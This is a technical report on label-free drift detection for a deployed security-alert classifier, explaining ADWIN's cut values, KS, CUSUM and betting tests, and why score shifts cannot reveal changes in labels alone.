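# Unlabelled score-shift triggers for updating a deployed classifier: how they work and how they fail

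## Why a deployed classifier needs a signal for updating

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam or not spam. Engineers train it on examples whose correct classes, or labels, they already know, then deploy it on inputs whose labels they do not know. Conditions change after training, so a classifier that worked well in January may work badly in June. Retraining on new examples can fix this, but someone has to take the time to label them, so the operator needs a signal for when to retrain. A score-shift trigger is one candidate that needs no labels. It applies a statistical test to the classifier's outputs, which are available as soon as each input arrives, and raises an alarm when their distribution appears to have moved.

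### A classifier that screens security alerts

Large organisations run security operations centres, where analysts watch networks and computers for attacks. Detection software sends them thousands of alerts a day, most of them harmless, so it makes sense to have a classifier screen the alerts before a person looks at them. In *PACT*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) studied how to keep such a classifier up to date. They used an ensemble of decision trees that takes five facts about each alert: its category, its severity, two network port numbers and the time since the previous alert. They trained it once on past alerts and then froze it.

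For each alert x, the classifier computes a score p(x), its estimated probability that the alert is malicious. Only alerts with p(x) ≥ θ go to an analyst, where θ is a decision threshold that need not be 0.5. In the first version of the work, the team picked the threshold with the best F1, which combines recall with the share of flagged alerts that are malicious. In a later version, which renames the system STRAL, they picked the lowest threshold that flagged at most one in a thousand harmless alerts in a pre-deployment sample.

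Recall is the share of truly malicious alerts that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless alerts that it flags. Harmless alerts are so common that even a tiny false-positive rate produces many false alerts. At a rate of 0.1%, a day with a million events brings about a thousand, which is why Ndichu and colleagues count false positives per million benign events (FP/1M). The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement from one working centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. A million alerts at that rate contain a hundred real ones, so even a classifier with perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would send analysts ten false alerts for each real one.

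Calibration is a separate property: agreement between scores and frequencies. If a classifier has it, then among alerts that score 0.8 about 80% turn out to be malicious. Poor calibration can go together with good recall and a low false-positive rate, since those two depend only on which side of the threshold each alert falls. (In the STRAL version the team also uses "calibration" for the act of setting the threshold, which is a different thing.)

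Analysts' time limits the supply of labels, because someone has to investigate an alert to learn whether it was malicious. *SherAgent* (2026), a paper on automating that work, reports from a user study that analysts need 10 to 20 minutes for one high-severity alert. Past cases are of limited help, because over half of the alerts in the paper's sample were first-time occurrences. In one of the STRAL experiments, the system used fifty labels for each update it proposed, which would take 8 to 17 hours at that rate. Routine alerts probably take less time, but people can still supply only a few dozen labels at a time, while events arrive by the hundred thousand.

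### How the data can change

Attackers adopt new tactics, companies install new software, and administrators reconfigure the tools that generate the alerts. These changes affect a classifier in different ways. The usual way to sort them starts from the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y, which factors as either P(y|x)P(x) or P(x|y)P(y).

*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the main kinds of change with a classifier that sorts property news into relevant and irrelevant articles for someone looking for an apartment. If the news site gets a new editor, the writing style may change while articles about dwelling houses remain the relevant ones. This is covariate shift, in which P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. If a crisis brings more articles about dwelling houses and fewer about holiday homes, all written as before, the result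 is prior shift, in which P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. If the reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday, the articles stay the same, but the relevant ones become irrelevant and vice versa. This is concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and labels.

The last case can also arise in security. Suppose a company ends its contract with a firm that had permission to probe its network for weaknesses. If the same probes continue, they are now attacks, but they produce the same alerts as before.

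Prior shift, a change in the class shares, can also change P(y|x). Take a calibrated classifier, a stream in which 1% of alerts are malicious, and an alert that scores 0.8. If the malicious share falls to 0.1% and the alerts within each class look the same as before, Bayes' rule puts the chance that this alert is malicious at about 28%. The classifier still scores it 0.8, so it is no longer calibrated. Recall and the false-positive rate are unchanged, because each is a proportion within one class. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, separate the categories by the direction of causation. They allow covariate shift only where the inputs determine the label, as a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and prior shift only where the label determines the inputs, as a disease determines symptoms. For a classifier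 of security alerts, it is often unclear which description fits. The practical rule is to call a change prior shift when the class shares alone explain it, and to keep "concept drift" for changes they do not fully explain.

Much of the literature uses "concept drift" more broadly, for any change in P(x, y). In *Learning under Concept Drift*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020) acknowledge the narrow usage but adopt the broad one, on the grounds that a growing number of publications do so and that the different changes usually occur together. Gama and colleagues also define the term broadly and call the narrow kind "real" concept drift. In their survey *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, Khan and Sadaoui (2026) likewise separate "real" drift from "virtual" drift, which is covariate shift. These categories are hard to apply, even for specialists. In their card-fraud example, Khan and Sadaoui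 class holiday shopping as real drift and new fraud tactics as virtual drift, but one could well defend the reverse. From here on, this report uses "concept drift" only in the narrow sense.

### From score to update

The system that Ndichu and colleagues built runs in a loop, and most systems with a score-shift trigger have roughly the same steps.

1. The classifier computes a score for each arriving alert.
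2. A change test runs on the stream of scores. Here it is ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which compares the mean score in the older and newer parts of a window.
3. If the difference is too large for chance to explain easily, the trigger raises an alarm.
4. A query rule chooses which events to send for labelling. The team's rule draws on a buffer of the latest 5,000 events and takes half its picks from those closest to the threshold and half from those with the highest scores.
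5. Once at least 32 labels have accumulated, the system trains a candidate by adding a limited number of trees to the existing ensemble.
6. The candidate replaces the current classifier, or it does not. In the first version replacement was automatic. The later version also tests a safeguard called Guard, which checks each candidate against past labelled data and can reject it.

The alarm, the query and the update are separate decisions, and any of them can happen or fail without the others. An alarm during the cooldown period after an update leads to no query. A query leads to no update if it brings the total to fewer than 32 labels. In one experiment, Guard rejected all 71 candidate updates, after the system had used 3,550 labels to produce them. *Active learning for data streams* (Cacciarelli and Kulahci, 2023), a survey of methods for choosing what to label, also treats which events to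 choose, when to query and when to update the model as separate questions.

A correct alarm can therefore lead to a bad update. If the query rule picks only events near the threshold, nearly all of them may be harmless, leaving the update with few or no examples of attacks. An update on a few dozen recent events can also overfit them, or lower the false-positive rate but reduce recall.

A false alarm can lead to a better classifier because retraining on recent data often helps. In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) point out that detectors which fire more often tend to produce better classifiers, up to a point, and that an improvement after an alarm is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that the detector found drift. This seems right, so accuracy figures for a whole adaptive system are weak evidence of how well its trigger detects drift.

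### Scores, errors or inputs

The most direct trigger would monitor the classifier's mistakes. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), one of the most cited algorithms in the field, does this. Lu and colleagues describe it as tracking the error rate as labels come in. The system begins to train a replacement when the error rate passes a warning level, and switches to the replacement when the rate passes a higher level. Such a trigger is based on the quantity the operator cares about. Error-based detectors may miss changes that have no immediate effect on performance. Khan and Sadaoui list this as a drawback, but it seems more like an advantage for someone deciding when to pay for labels.

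DDM needs the labels first. Tan (2025), of the payments company American Express, notes in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* that much drift research assumes true labels arrive immediately after each prediction. In alert screening they do not. If 1% of alerts are malicious, fifty alerts picked at random for labelling contain on average half a malicious one, which is too few to estimate recall.

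An operator can also test the raw inputs, without labels. They can compare the recent distribution of each feature with a reference sample, for instance with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Or they can train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and infer a change if it succeeds. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) lists this second approach among the standard label-free methods. Both approaches react to changes in features that the deployed classifier barely uses, and a system with many features has many chances to raise an alarm.

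A trigger on scores falls between the two. Like an input trigger, it needs no labels. It reduces each input to one number that reflects what the classifier treats as important, so a change in an unused feature doesn't affect the scores. This reduction also loses information. For a frozen classifier, the score is a fixed function of the input, so any change in the score distribution means the input distribution has changed too, but many input changes don't alter the score distribution, such as the arrival of a new kind of attack that scores as low as ordinary traffic. Because the trigger uses no labels, a shift in scores shows only that the classifier's outputs have changed. Ndichu and colleagues treat their ADWIN alarms as heuristic evidence of a score shift and don't claim to have detected concept drift.

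### Three kinds of error

Random variation can set off a trigger even when the score distribution has not changed, which is called a statistical false alarm. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run once a day on fresh data, will fire about 18 times a year on a stable stream. At fifty labels per alarm and 10 to 20 minutes per label, those alarms would take analysts 150 to 300 hours a year. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, describes how small false-alarm rates add up under continuous monitoring until engineers begin to ignore the alarms or switch them off.

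In a harmless-shift alarm, the test correctly detects that the scores have moved, but the classifier works as well as before. One of the datasets in the alert-screening experiments contains 28 quiet days followed by a 47-minute burst of attacks. If those attacks resemble the ones in the training data, many of them will get high scores, the mean score will jump, and the trigger will fire even though the classifier is working correctly. A better statistical test will not prevent this alarm, because the shift is real. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that, for alarms, the distinction between harmful and benign shifts matters more than the one between covariate shift and prior shift, since unnecessary alarms cause delay and expense. They also waste labels, and an unnecessary update can damage a working classifier.

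Whether a shift counts as harmless depends on the measure and on how much loss the operator will accept. The fall in malicious alerts from 1% to 0.1%, for example, would be harmless if the operator measures recall but harmful if the operator measures calibration. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) calls a shift harmful when the model's running error exceeds its original error by more than a set tolerance.

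The third error is missed degradation, in which performance falls but the trigger does not fire. The change may be too small or too slow for the test to detect, or it may not affect the scores at all. The company that ended its contract with the outside testers is an example of the last case. Its alerts are the same, so the scores are the same, and *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) argues that no monitor can detect such a change without labels. In alert screening, the result is attacks that no analyst ever looks at. The degradation can also go on for a long time if labels are collected only after an alarm, because nobody collects the labels that would reveal it.

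A stricter test produces fewer statistical false alarms, but it reacts more slowly to real changes and misses more of the small ones. However, a harmless burst of attacks can move the scores much further than a damaging change in tactics. In that case, any setting strict enough to ignore the burst will also miss the change in tactics.

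## How adaptive windowing raises an alarm on a stream of scores

A change test compares recent scores with older ones, so someone has to choose the window length, which is the number of scores that count as recent. The mean of a few hundred scores reacts quickly but fluctuates by chance, while the mean of fifty thousand is steady but can take a long time to shift after a new kind of attack begins. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, proposed ADWIN so that users would not have to guess the right length. Its window grows while the data look stable and shrinks when they seem to have changed.

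ADWIN works on any stream of numbers within a fixed range. Assis and Souza (2023) point out in *ADWIN-U* that virtually everyone in the literature has used it to track a classifier's performance, which requires labels. The algorithm does not need labels and runs the same way on a stream of scores.

### Growing and cutting the window

Each time a score arrives, ADWIN goes through these steps:

1. It adds the score to the new end of the window W.
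2. It splits W into an older part W₀, with n₀ scores, and a newer part W₁, with n₁ scores. It tries every possible split.
3. For each split it computes the mean of both parts and compares the difference with a cut value, ε_cut, which depends on n₀ and n₁.
4. If the difference reaches the cut value for any split, it drops scores from the old end of W and tests the splits again. It stops dropping when no split exceeds its cut value.

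A score-shift trigger raises an alarm whenever the window shrinks. Because the test uses the absolute difference, either a rise or a fall in the mean can cause an alarm.

ADWIN tries every split because the time of a change is unknown. If the mean jumped 500 scores ago, the split that puts exactly those 500 scores in W₁ shows the full jump. Any other split mixes old and new scores in one part, so it shows a smaller difference.

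Once ADWIN has dropped the old scores, its window contains only scores at the new level. The alarms then stop whether or not anyone has retrained the classifier, so an operator who ignores the first alarm may not get another.

### The cut value

The cut value has to be large enough that chance rarely produces such a difference, and chance differences are larger when either part is short. ADWIN measures the combined length with

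m = 1 / (1/n₀ + 1/n₁),

which for two equal halves is half the length of one of them. (Assis and Souza call m the harmonic mean of the two lengths. The harmonic mean is in fact twice this number, and using it would make the cut too small.) The other ingredient is the confidence setting δ. A window of n scores has almost n possible splits, each with its own chance of a false alarm, so the algorithm divides δ among them and uses δ′ = δ/n for each.

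The first form of the cut comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far the mean of independent, bounded numbers is likely to stray from its expected value:

ε_cut = √( ln(4/δ′) / (2m) )

For a window of 2,000 scores split into two halves of 1,000, with δ = 0.002, m is 500 and δ′ is 0.002/2,000 = 0.000001. The natural logarithm of 4/δ′, or 4,000,000, is about 15.2, so the cut is √(15.2/1,000), or about 0.123. This split raises an alarm only if the mean score differs between the halves by more than about 12.3 percentage points.

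That is far too coarse for alert screening, where nearly all scores sit close to zero. Hoeffding's inequality assumes the worst about the spread of the data, or as *Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams* (2026) puts it, the bound is "variance-blind". Bifet and Gavaldà's second form uses the observed variance of the window, σ²:

ε_cut = √( 2σ² ln(2/δ′) / m ) + 2 ln(2/δ′) / (3m)

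If the scores are almost all 0 or 1 and 1% of them are ones, σ² is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. With the same two halves, the first term is 0.024 and the second is 0.019, so the cut is about 0.043.

If the older half contains 10 ones, the newer half needs 80, a share of 8%, before the difference exceeds the cut and the split fires. σ² is the variance of the whole window, including the new scores, so extra ones raise both σ² and the cut. Without that increase, the split would fire once the share of ones in the newer half passed roughly 5%.

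The variance form gives a smaller cut than the Hoeffding form when the scores vary little, as they do for most security classifiers. But if half of the scores are ones, σ² reaches its maximum of 0.25 and the cut is 0.140, slightly above the Hoeffding figure.

### Buckets that make the test cheap

Storing every score and testing every split would be slow on a long window. Bifet and Gavaldà's ADWIN2 is a faster version that groups the scores into buckets and stores only a summary of each. Nearly all software uses this version. For each bucket, Menelaus, an open-source Python library for detecting drift, stores the sum of the scores and the sum of their squared deviations from the bucket's mean.

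Each new score starts as a bucket of size 1. The library allows at most five buckets of each size. When a sixth bucket of size 1 appears, the two oldest merge into a bucket of size 2. When a sixth bucket of size 2 appears, the two oldest of that size merge into a bucket of size 4, and so on. Merging keeps the totals exact. The two sums are added together, and for two buckets of k scores each, with means a and b, the merged sum of squared deviations is the sum of the two old ones plus k(a − b)²/2.

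The buckets therefore summarize recent scores in fine detail and older ones more coarsely. A window of 2,000 scores needs about forty buckets, and a window of a million needs about eighty. ADWIN tests only the splits between buckets, and it shrinks the window by dropping the entire oldest bucket.

Summarising scores in buckets makes it harder to locate a change exactly. Except for the smallest ones, each bucket is at most about a quarter as long as the stretch of scores that came after it. If a change happened 6,000 scores ago, the nearest boundary may be several hundred scores off, which dilutes the difference a little and delays the alarm. This loss of accuracy seems small, given that eighty summaries replace a million numbers.

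### What the guarantees promise

Bifet and Gavaldà prove two statements about the Hoeffding form. Both refer to a single time step.

- **False alarms.** If the expected score has been constant throughout the window, the probability that ADWIN shrinks the window at this step is at most δ.
- **Detection.** If for some split the expected means of the two parts differ by more than 2ε_cut, then with probability at least 1 − δ ADWIN shrinks the window to W₁ or to something shorter.

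The first statement follows from Hoeffding's inequality. For independent scores between 0 and 1 that all have the same expected value, the chance that the two sample means differ by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2mε²). With ε set to the cut value, this bound equals δ′/2, or δ/(2n). There are fewer than n splits, so the chance that any of them triggers an alarm is below δ/2, within the stated limit of δ.

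In the worked example, 2ε_cut is about 0.247, so the second statement guarantees detection for that split only if the mean score has moved by about a quarter of the whole scale. Smaller changes will often trigger an alarm, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

The first guarantee limits the chance of a false alarm only at each individual step. Statisticians who study continuous monitoring usually ask for something stronger. One common measure is the average run length, which *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) defines as the expected time until a false alarm when there is no change. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) lists two more: the probability of a false alarm by some fixed horizon, and the probability of one over the entire stream. ADWIN's bound provides only weak control over these measures. With δ = 0.002, it implies an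 average wait of at least 250 tests before a false alarm, and over a million tests it would allow 2,000 false alarms.

One can extend the bound to a fixed horizon by dividing δ among the time steps, just as ADWIN divides it among the splits. *Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams* applies this correction to its own detector. Even a large reduction in δ raises the cut fairly little, because δ enters the cut only through a logarithm. Suppose an operator tests once every 32 scores and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm in a million scores. Each of the 31,250 tests then uses δ = 0.0000016, which raises the cut in the example with 1% ones from 0.043 to 0.058.

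The bound is an upper limit, and on independent scores the actual false-alarm rate should be far below it. In the variance form, when δ′ is one in a million, the square-root term alone sets the cut at 5.4 standard deviations of the difference between the two means. Adding the second term raises the cut in the example to almost ten standard deviations. Consecutive windows also share nearly all their scores, so a million tests give far fewer than a million independent chances of a false alarm. The actual rate has to be measured by running ADWIN on null streams.

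The assumption of independence is the more serious weakness. One incident can produce dozens of near-identical alerts within seconds, all with about the same score. If scores come in runs of 20 identical values, 1,000 scores carry as much information as 50 independent ones, and the standard deviation of their mean is about 4.5 times as large. ADWIN's threshold does not adjust for this, because it depends on the variance of the individual scores, which is unchanged. A cut that was almost ten standard deviations away is now about two away, so false alarms could be common even if the underlying mix of alerts never changes.

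The variance form adds a further gap because it treats the observed variance as the true variance. Rigorous versions, known as empirical Bernstein bounds, include a larger second term to cover the error in estimating the variance. The difference is negligible for large windows and matters mostly when one part of the split is short.

### How common software departs from the paper

Menelaus by default tests only when the number of scores received is a multiple of 32, which saves computation. It also requires at least five scores in each part. *ADWINConfig* in Frouros, another Python library, has the same interval, minimum and default δ of 0.002. The interval is visible in the example for CapyMOA's *ADWIN*, where the data jump at position 999 and the alarms come at positions 1023 and 1055, 32 apart. A delay of up to 31 scores hardly matters in a stream of hundreds of thousands. Testing less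 often also lowers the number of false alarms that the bound allows, to about 62 per million scores at δ = 0.002.

A second departure, with a larger effect, is that Menelaus computes δ′ as δ/ln n instead of δ/n. According to a comment in the code, Bifet considered this sufficient in practice. Dividing by less than n makes some sense, because the bucketed version tests far fewer than n splits. But for a window of 2,000 scores, ln n is only 7.6, while the number of splits is around forty. Summing the error over forty splits gives a bound of about 1% per test, five times the nominal δ. Menelaus also offers the Hoeffding form as an option for rigorous guarantees, but this option keeps the ln n and so does not meet the paper's condition either. The library's documentation describes δ as the maximum probability that ADWIN detects drift incorrectly, without saying that this applies to one test at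 a time.

In the worked example, the change lowers the cut from 0.043 to 0.031, so the newer half needs 56 ones to raise an alarm instead of 80. The table below shows the effect on detection time for a window that already holds 100,000 stable scores, all 0 or 1, with δ = 0.002 and the variance form. The figures are calculated by assuming that the new stretch contains exactly the expected number of ones and that the window is split where that stretch begins.

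| Share of ones before and after | New scores needed, δ′ = δ/n | New scores needed, δ′ = δ/ln n |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 3% | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 1% to 2% | 6,500 | 3,100 |
| 1% to 0% | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.1% to 0% | 76,000 | 33,000 |

The last two rows cover alert screening when attackers switch to a method that the classifier scores near zero, so every high score disappears. ADWIN then needs several thousand alerts to react if 1% of alerts used to score high, and tens of thousands if 0.1% did. In the meantime, the classifier may be missing every attack.

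ADWIN takes even longer to detect slow change. Suppose the share of ones starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point every 100,000 scores. With δ′ = δ/n and a window that starts empty, ADWIN would fire after about 102,000 scores, when the share has doubled. A sudden doubling takes 6,500 scores to detect. But ADWIN keeps the old scores until it fires, so a slow change can build up within the window.

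Implementations differ on the default δ. Menelaus and Frouros use 0.002, but an R implementation by CEFET-RJ DAL, a Brazilian research group, uses 0.00002. Because the cut depends on the logarithm of δ, this hundredfold reduction raises it only from 0.043 to 0.053 in the worked example. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) calibrated ADWIN on labelled errors and found that 0.002 gave no alarms before the drift, while 0.001 sometimes missed an abrupt drift entirely. Halving δ raises the cut in the worked example by about 3%, so any drift missed for that reason must have been barely detectable at 0.002.

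### What a test of means cannot see

ADWIN compares means, so it cannot detect a change that leaves the mean the same. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 alerts are attacks that score 0.9, and the rest are harmless and score 0.01. The scores add up to 189, for a mean of 0.0189. Then half of the attacks adopt a new technique and their scores drop to 0.01, while a software update raises the scores of 445 harmless alerts from 0.01 to 0.11. With a decision threshold of 0.5, recall falls from 100% to 50%. The scores still add up to 189, so ADWIN cannot detect the change, even with more data from the new distribution.

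An exact balance like this is unlikely, but a partial one is enough to hide a change for a long time. Scores that spread out from the middle towards both ends can also leave the mean unchanged. One remedy is to feed ADWIN a different number, such as 1 when the score exceeds the decision threshold and 0 otherwise. In the example above, the share of ones would fall from 1% to 0.5%. Any such choice will still hide some changes. This one would hide a shift from 0.9 to 0.6, because both scores are above the threshold.

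### Comparing whole distributions

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the whole distribution of scores in two samples. For every value x, it computes the share of scores at or below x in each sample. The test statistic D is the largest difference between the two shares at any x. A change in the spread or shape of the scores can raise D even if the mean stays the same.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) uses the test to monitor classifiers that screen prompts to language models for harmful content. The monitor stores the first w scores of the stream as a fixed reference, with w set to 100 or 200. Each time a new score arrives, it compares the latest w scores with this reference and raises an alarm if D exceeds a threshold. It raises no alarm during the first 2w scores.

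The textbook threshold for two samples of 100, at a 5% false-alarm rate, is about 0.19. That threshold is meant for a single comparison, so a monitor that makes thousands will eventually raise a false alarm. Leong therefore sets the threshold by simulating 50 streams without any shift, recording the largest D in each, and taking the 97th percentile of those maxima. This controls false alarms over streams of the tested length if real traffic resembles the simulated streams. The threshold is a rough estimate, though, because with only 50 streams it depends on the two or three largest maxima.

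Unlike ADWIN, a monitor with a frozen reference keeps raising the alarm after a lasting shift in the scores until someone replaces the reference. This suits a classifier that nobody has updated, since the problem remains. But if the first 100 scores were unusual, the monitor will compare everything with a bad sample. KSWIN, a better-known variant that Leong describes for contrast, compares the newest scores in a sliding window with a random sample of the older ones in the same window. This avoids a stale reference, but *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* explains that a detector with a rolling reference may miss a change if it keeps no earlier evidence, because the reference and the current window can both end up containing only scores from after the change.

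The KS test is also weak at detecting changes in rare high scores, where security classifiers most need it. If 1% of alerts score high and all of them vanish, D can rise by only 0.01, apart from noise. Even with an enormous reference sample, the textbook threshold for a single 5% test falls to 0.01 only when the recent window holds about 18,500 scores. ADWIN needs 6,000 in the same situation, under a much stricter error setting. The textbook KS threshold needs more because, like Hoeffding's inequality, it ignores how little the scores normally vary. Setting the threshold from simulated streams can recover some of the lost sensitivity, but a window of 100 or 200 scores still cannot show the loss of high scores that normally appear in it only once or twice.

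### Adding up small deviations

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, goes back to work by E. S. Page in 1954. It keeps a single running total. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), a paper on monitoring groups of interacting AI agents, gives the one-sided form, here with k for the slack to avoid confusion with ADWIN's δ:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ₀ − k), starting from S₀ = 0

For each new score x_t, the detector adds x_t − (μ₀ + k) to a running total, where μ₀ is the normal mean and k is a constant. If the total would fall below zero, the detector sets it to zero. When the total reaches a threshold h, the detector raises an alarm and resets the total.

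Suppose the scores are 0 or 1, the normal mean is 0.01 and the slack is 0.01. Each 1 adds 0.98 to the running total and each 0 subtracts 0.02. In normal conditions the total loses 0.01 per score on average, so it keeps returning to zero. If the share of 1s rises to 5%, the total gains 0.03 per score on average and reaches a threshold of 5 after about 167 scores. A higher threshold delays detection in proportion but makes false alarms much rarer.

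CUSUM needs no window or splits and catches small, lasting shifts well, but the operator has to supply the normal mean and choose a slack that suits the size of shift they care about. With a slack of 0.01, a rise from 1% to 1.5% would not accumulate on average, because it is smaller than the slack. The one-sided form also ignores falls, so detecting that all the high scores have vanished requires a second total of downward deviations.

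The Page–Hinkley test can be used without knowing the normal mean. In Menelaus's version, the detector updates a running mean of all observations so far, adds each new deviation from that mean to a cumulative sum, and raises an alarm when the sum has moved too far from its earlier maximum or minimum. The weakness is that after a change, the running mean moves towards the new level and the deviations shrink. This happens slowly when the history is long, but early in a stream it can hide the change.

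CapyMOA's default settings for this test are worth checking before using it on scores. They may be sensible for error rates of 20% or 30%, but they are poorly matched to a classifier that rarely gives a high score. At each update, CapyMOA multiplies the previous total by 0.9999 so that old evidence fades, subtracts a slack of 0.005, and raises an alarm if the total is above 50. With a constant excess of e per score, after slack, the total levels off at 10,000 × e, so the mean score has to rise by at least 0.01 for the total to reach 50. If the share of ones rises tenfold from 0.1% to 1%, the total levels off around 40 and normally no alarm follows. If it rises from 1% to 5%, the alarm comes after about 1,500 scores.

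Unlike these detectors, a betting test limits the chance of a false alarm over an unlimited stream. Leong's version starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it at each step by 1 + λ(x_t − μ₀), where the detector chooses the bet λ before it sees x_t. If the expected score is μ₀, no betting strategy increases the wealth on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching a wealth of 1/α is at most α. A detector that raises an alarm at a wealth of 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. This bound requires μ₀ to be the true mean, but Leong estimates it from 500 scores, and any operator would also have to estimate it from a sample. Over a long enough stream, even a small error in that estimate can make the wealth grow when the scores haven't shifted.

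### Monitoring the shape of each input

ADWIN-U, by Assis and Souza, keeps ADWIN's window and cut value but fills the window with one number per input, calculated from that input's features. ADWIN then compares the means of those numbers. Assis and Souza tried ten statistics, including the mean, the variance, skewness (how lopsided a set of numbers is) and kurtosis (how heavy its tails are), and chose skewness and kurtosis, which gave the best accuracy.

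ADWIN-U computes skewness across the features of a single input. An input with feature values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 has a skewness of zero, and changing the last value to 10 raises the skewness to about 1.1. Tracking the skewness of recent scores would be a natural way to fix ADWIN's insensitivity to the shape of the score distribution, but ADWIN-U monitors inputs instead. In its recommended form, it keeps one window for each class and uses the classifier's prediction only to choose which window receives each input's skewness. An alarm in any window restarts them all.

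This makes most sense when the features are comparable, such as successive readings from one sensor. The five features in the alert classifier of Ndichu and colleagues are not comparable, so skewness across them would depend mainly on their units, and swapping an alert's two port numbers would not change it. Skewness and kurtosis can also fall outside 0 to 1, so ADWIN's guarantees do not apply unless someone rescales the values first.

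Assis and Souza also fed ADWIN the classifier's highest predicted probability for each input, which is the closest they came to a score stream. With two classes, this number is the larger of p and 1 − p. It measures the classifier's confidence in whichever class it predicts, so an attack whose score drops from 0.9 to 0.1 contributes 0.9 both before and after the drop. Keeping a separate window for each predicted class helps only partly, because the attack moves to the window for harmless alerts, where one value of 0.9 among thousands of other confident predictions hardly changes the mean.

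## What unlabelled scores can and cannot reveal about accuracy

Some weaknesses of these tests come from noise, and they shrink as more data come in. But even an operator who knew the exact distribution of the current scores could not tell from it alone whether accuracy had fallen.

In this example, a classifier's inputs fall into two groups of equal size. Inputs in group A get a score of 0.9, and 90% of them are positive. Inputs in group B get a score of 0.1, and 10% of them are positive, so the classifier is calibrated. The mean score is 0.5. With a decision threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels everything in A positive and everything in B negative, and it is right 90% of the time. The table shows the effect of three changes. D is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic between the old and new scores.

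| Change | Mean score | D | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 | 90% |
| A grows to 80% of traffic | 0.74 | 0.30 | 90% |
| Only half of A is now positive | 0.50 | 0 | 70% |
| A new group C, which scores 0.5 and is half positive, takes 40% of traffic from A and B equally | 0.50 | 0.20 | 74% |

When A's share grows, ADWIN at its usual settings raises an alarm after about 170 new scores if its window already holds 10,000 old ones. This is a harmless-shift alarm, because the classifier is right on 90% of both A and B, so changing the mix doesn't change its accuracy.

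When half of A turns negative, every input gets the same score as before. Accuracy falls by 20 percentage points, but there is no score shift to set off a trigger, so this is a missed degradation.

When group C arrives, the classifier classifies only half of it correctly. The mean score stays at exactly 0.5, so ADWIN cannot respond. The textbook KS threshold for two windows of 200 scores is about 0.14, so a KS test will usually detect the gap of 0.20.

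The largest shift in scores does no harm here, and the most harmful change produces no shift at all.

A drop in accuracy also does not imply that an update would help. If nothing in the inputs separates the positives in group C from the negatives, no classifier can exceed 74% on the new traffic, and labels used for retraining are wasted. If instead the positive share of A had fallen to 10%, the old classifier's scores would not change, but its accuracy would be 50%. A retrained classifier that reversed the decision for A would bring accuracy back to 90%.

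### Why no trigger can detect a change in the labels alone

A frozen classifier's scores depend only on its inputs, so if the distribution of inputs stays the same, the distribution of scores does too, whatever happens to the labels. If two streams have identical inputs in identical order, but the relation between inputs and labels has changed in only one of them, the classifier still produces the same scores on both. Any trigger that uses only scores therefore raises the same alarms on both.

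The trigger is therefore as likely to detect the change as it is to raise a false alarm on the unchanged stream. A monthly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 5% chance of catching such a change in any given month, purely by luck. Using a longer window or testing the raw inputs does not improve this, because the scores and inputs are the same in both streams.

Unlabelled scores alone do not set a lower limit on accuracy. In the example, accuracy is 100% if all of A is positive and all of B is negative, and 0% if the reverse is true, but the scores are the same in both cases. Inferring accuracy from unlabelled data therefore requires an assumption about how current labels relate to current inputs.

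Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, introduced several kinds of drift into a dataset of about 590,000 card transactions. A monitor that combined several label-free signals detected covariate shift and mixed drift every time, but did not detect concept drift when the inputs stayed the same. That failure was certain in advance, so the experiment checks the monitor but does not measure how often such changes occur.

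Solozobov argues that fraudsters exploit this blind spot by copying the statistical profile of legitimate transactions, but this seems only partly right. If fraudsters switch from transactions that score high to ones that look legitimate, the high scores disappear. This changes the overall distribution of inputs, and a monitor with enough data could detect the change. The monitor misses the new fraud if the old kind continues alongside it, or if fraud is so rare that the loss of the high scores can't be distinguished from random variation. The second case is a real possibility in alert screening.

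Which changes are undetectable depends on what the inputs include. *Inferring Concept Drift Without Labeled Data* (Cloudera Fast Forward Labs, 2021) describes a clothing shop that recommends items to a customer in the tropics. The customer moves to Alaska, so cold-weather clothes become relevant instead of light ones, while the shop's range stays the same. The example lists the customer's location among the inputs, so the change is undetectable only until someone updates the address, even though the example is meant to show concept drift with no change in the inputs. Similarly, a company could add a field to its security data recording which firms have permission to probe its network. The end of a contract would then change the inputs, though it would affect the scores only if the classifier used that field.

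### Žliobaitė's analysis

The alternative to unlabelled detection is to wait for labels, but a classifier can lose much of its accuracy during the wait. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) illustrates this with an artificial two-class stream containing three abrupt drifts. When labels arrived 10,000 inputs late, an ensemble that ran ADWIN on its errors detected the drifts about 10,000 inputs late. In the meantime, its accuracy fell below 50%, which is worse than guessing on that stream.

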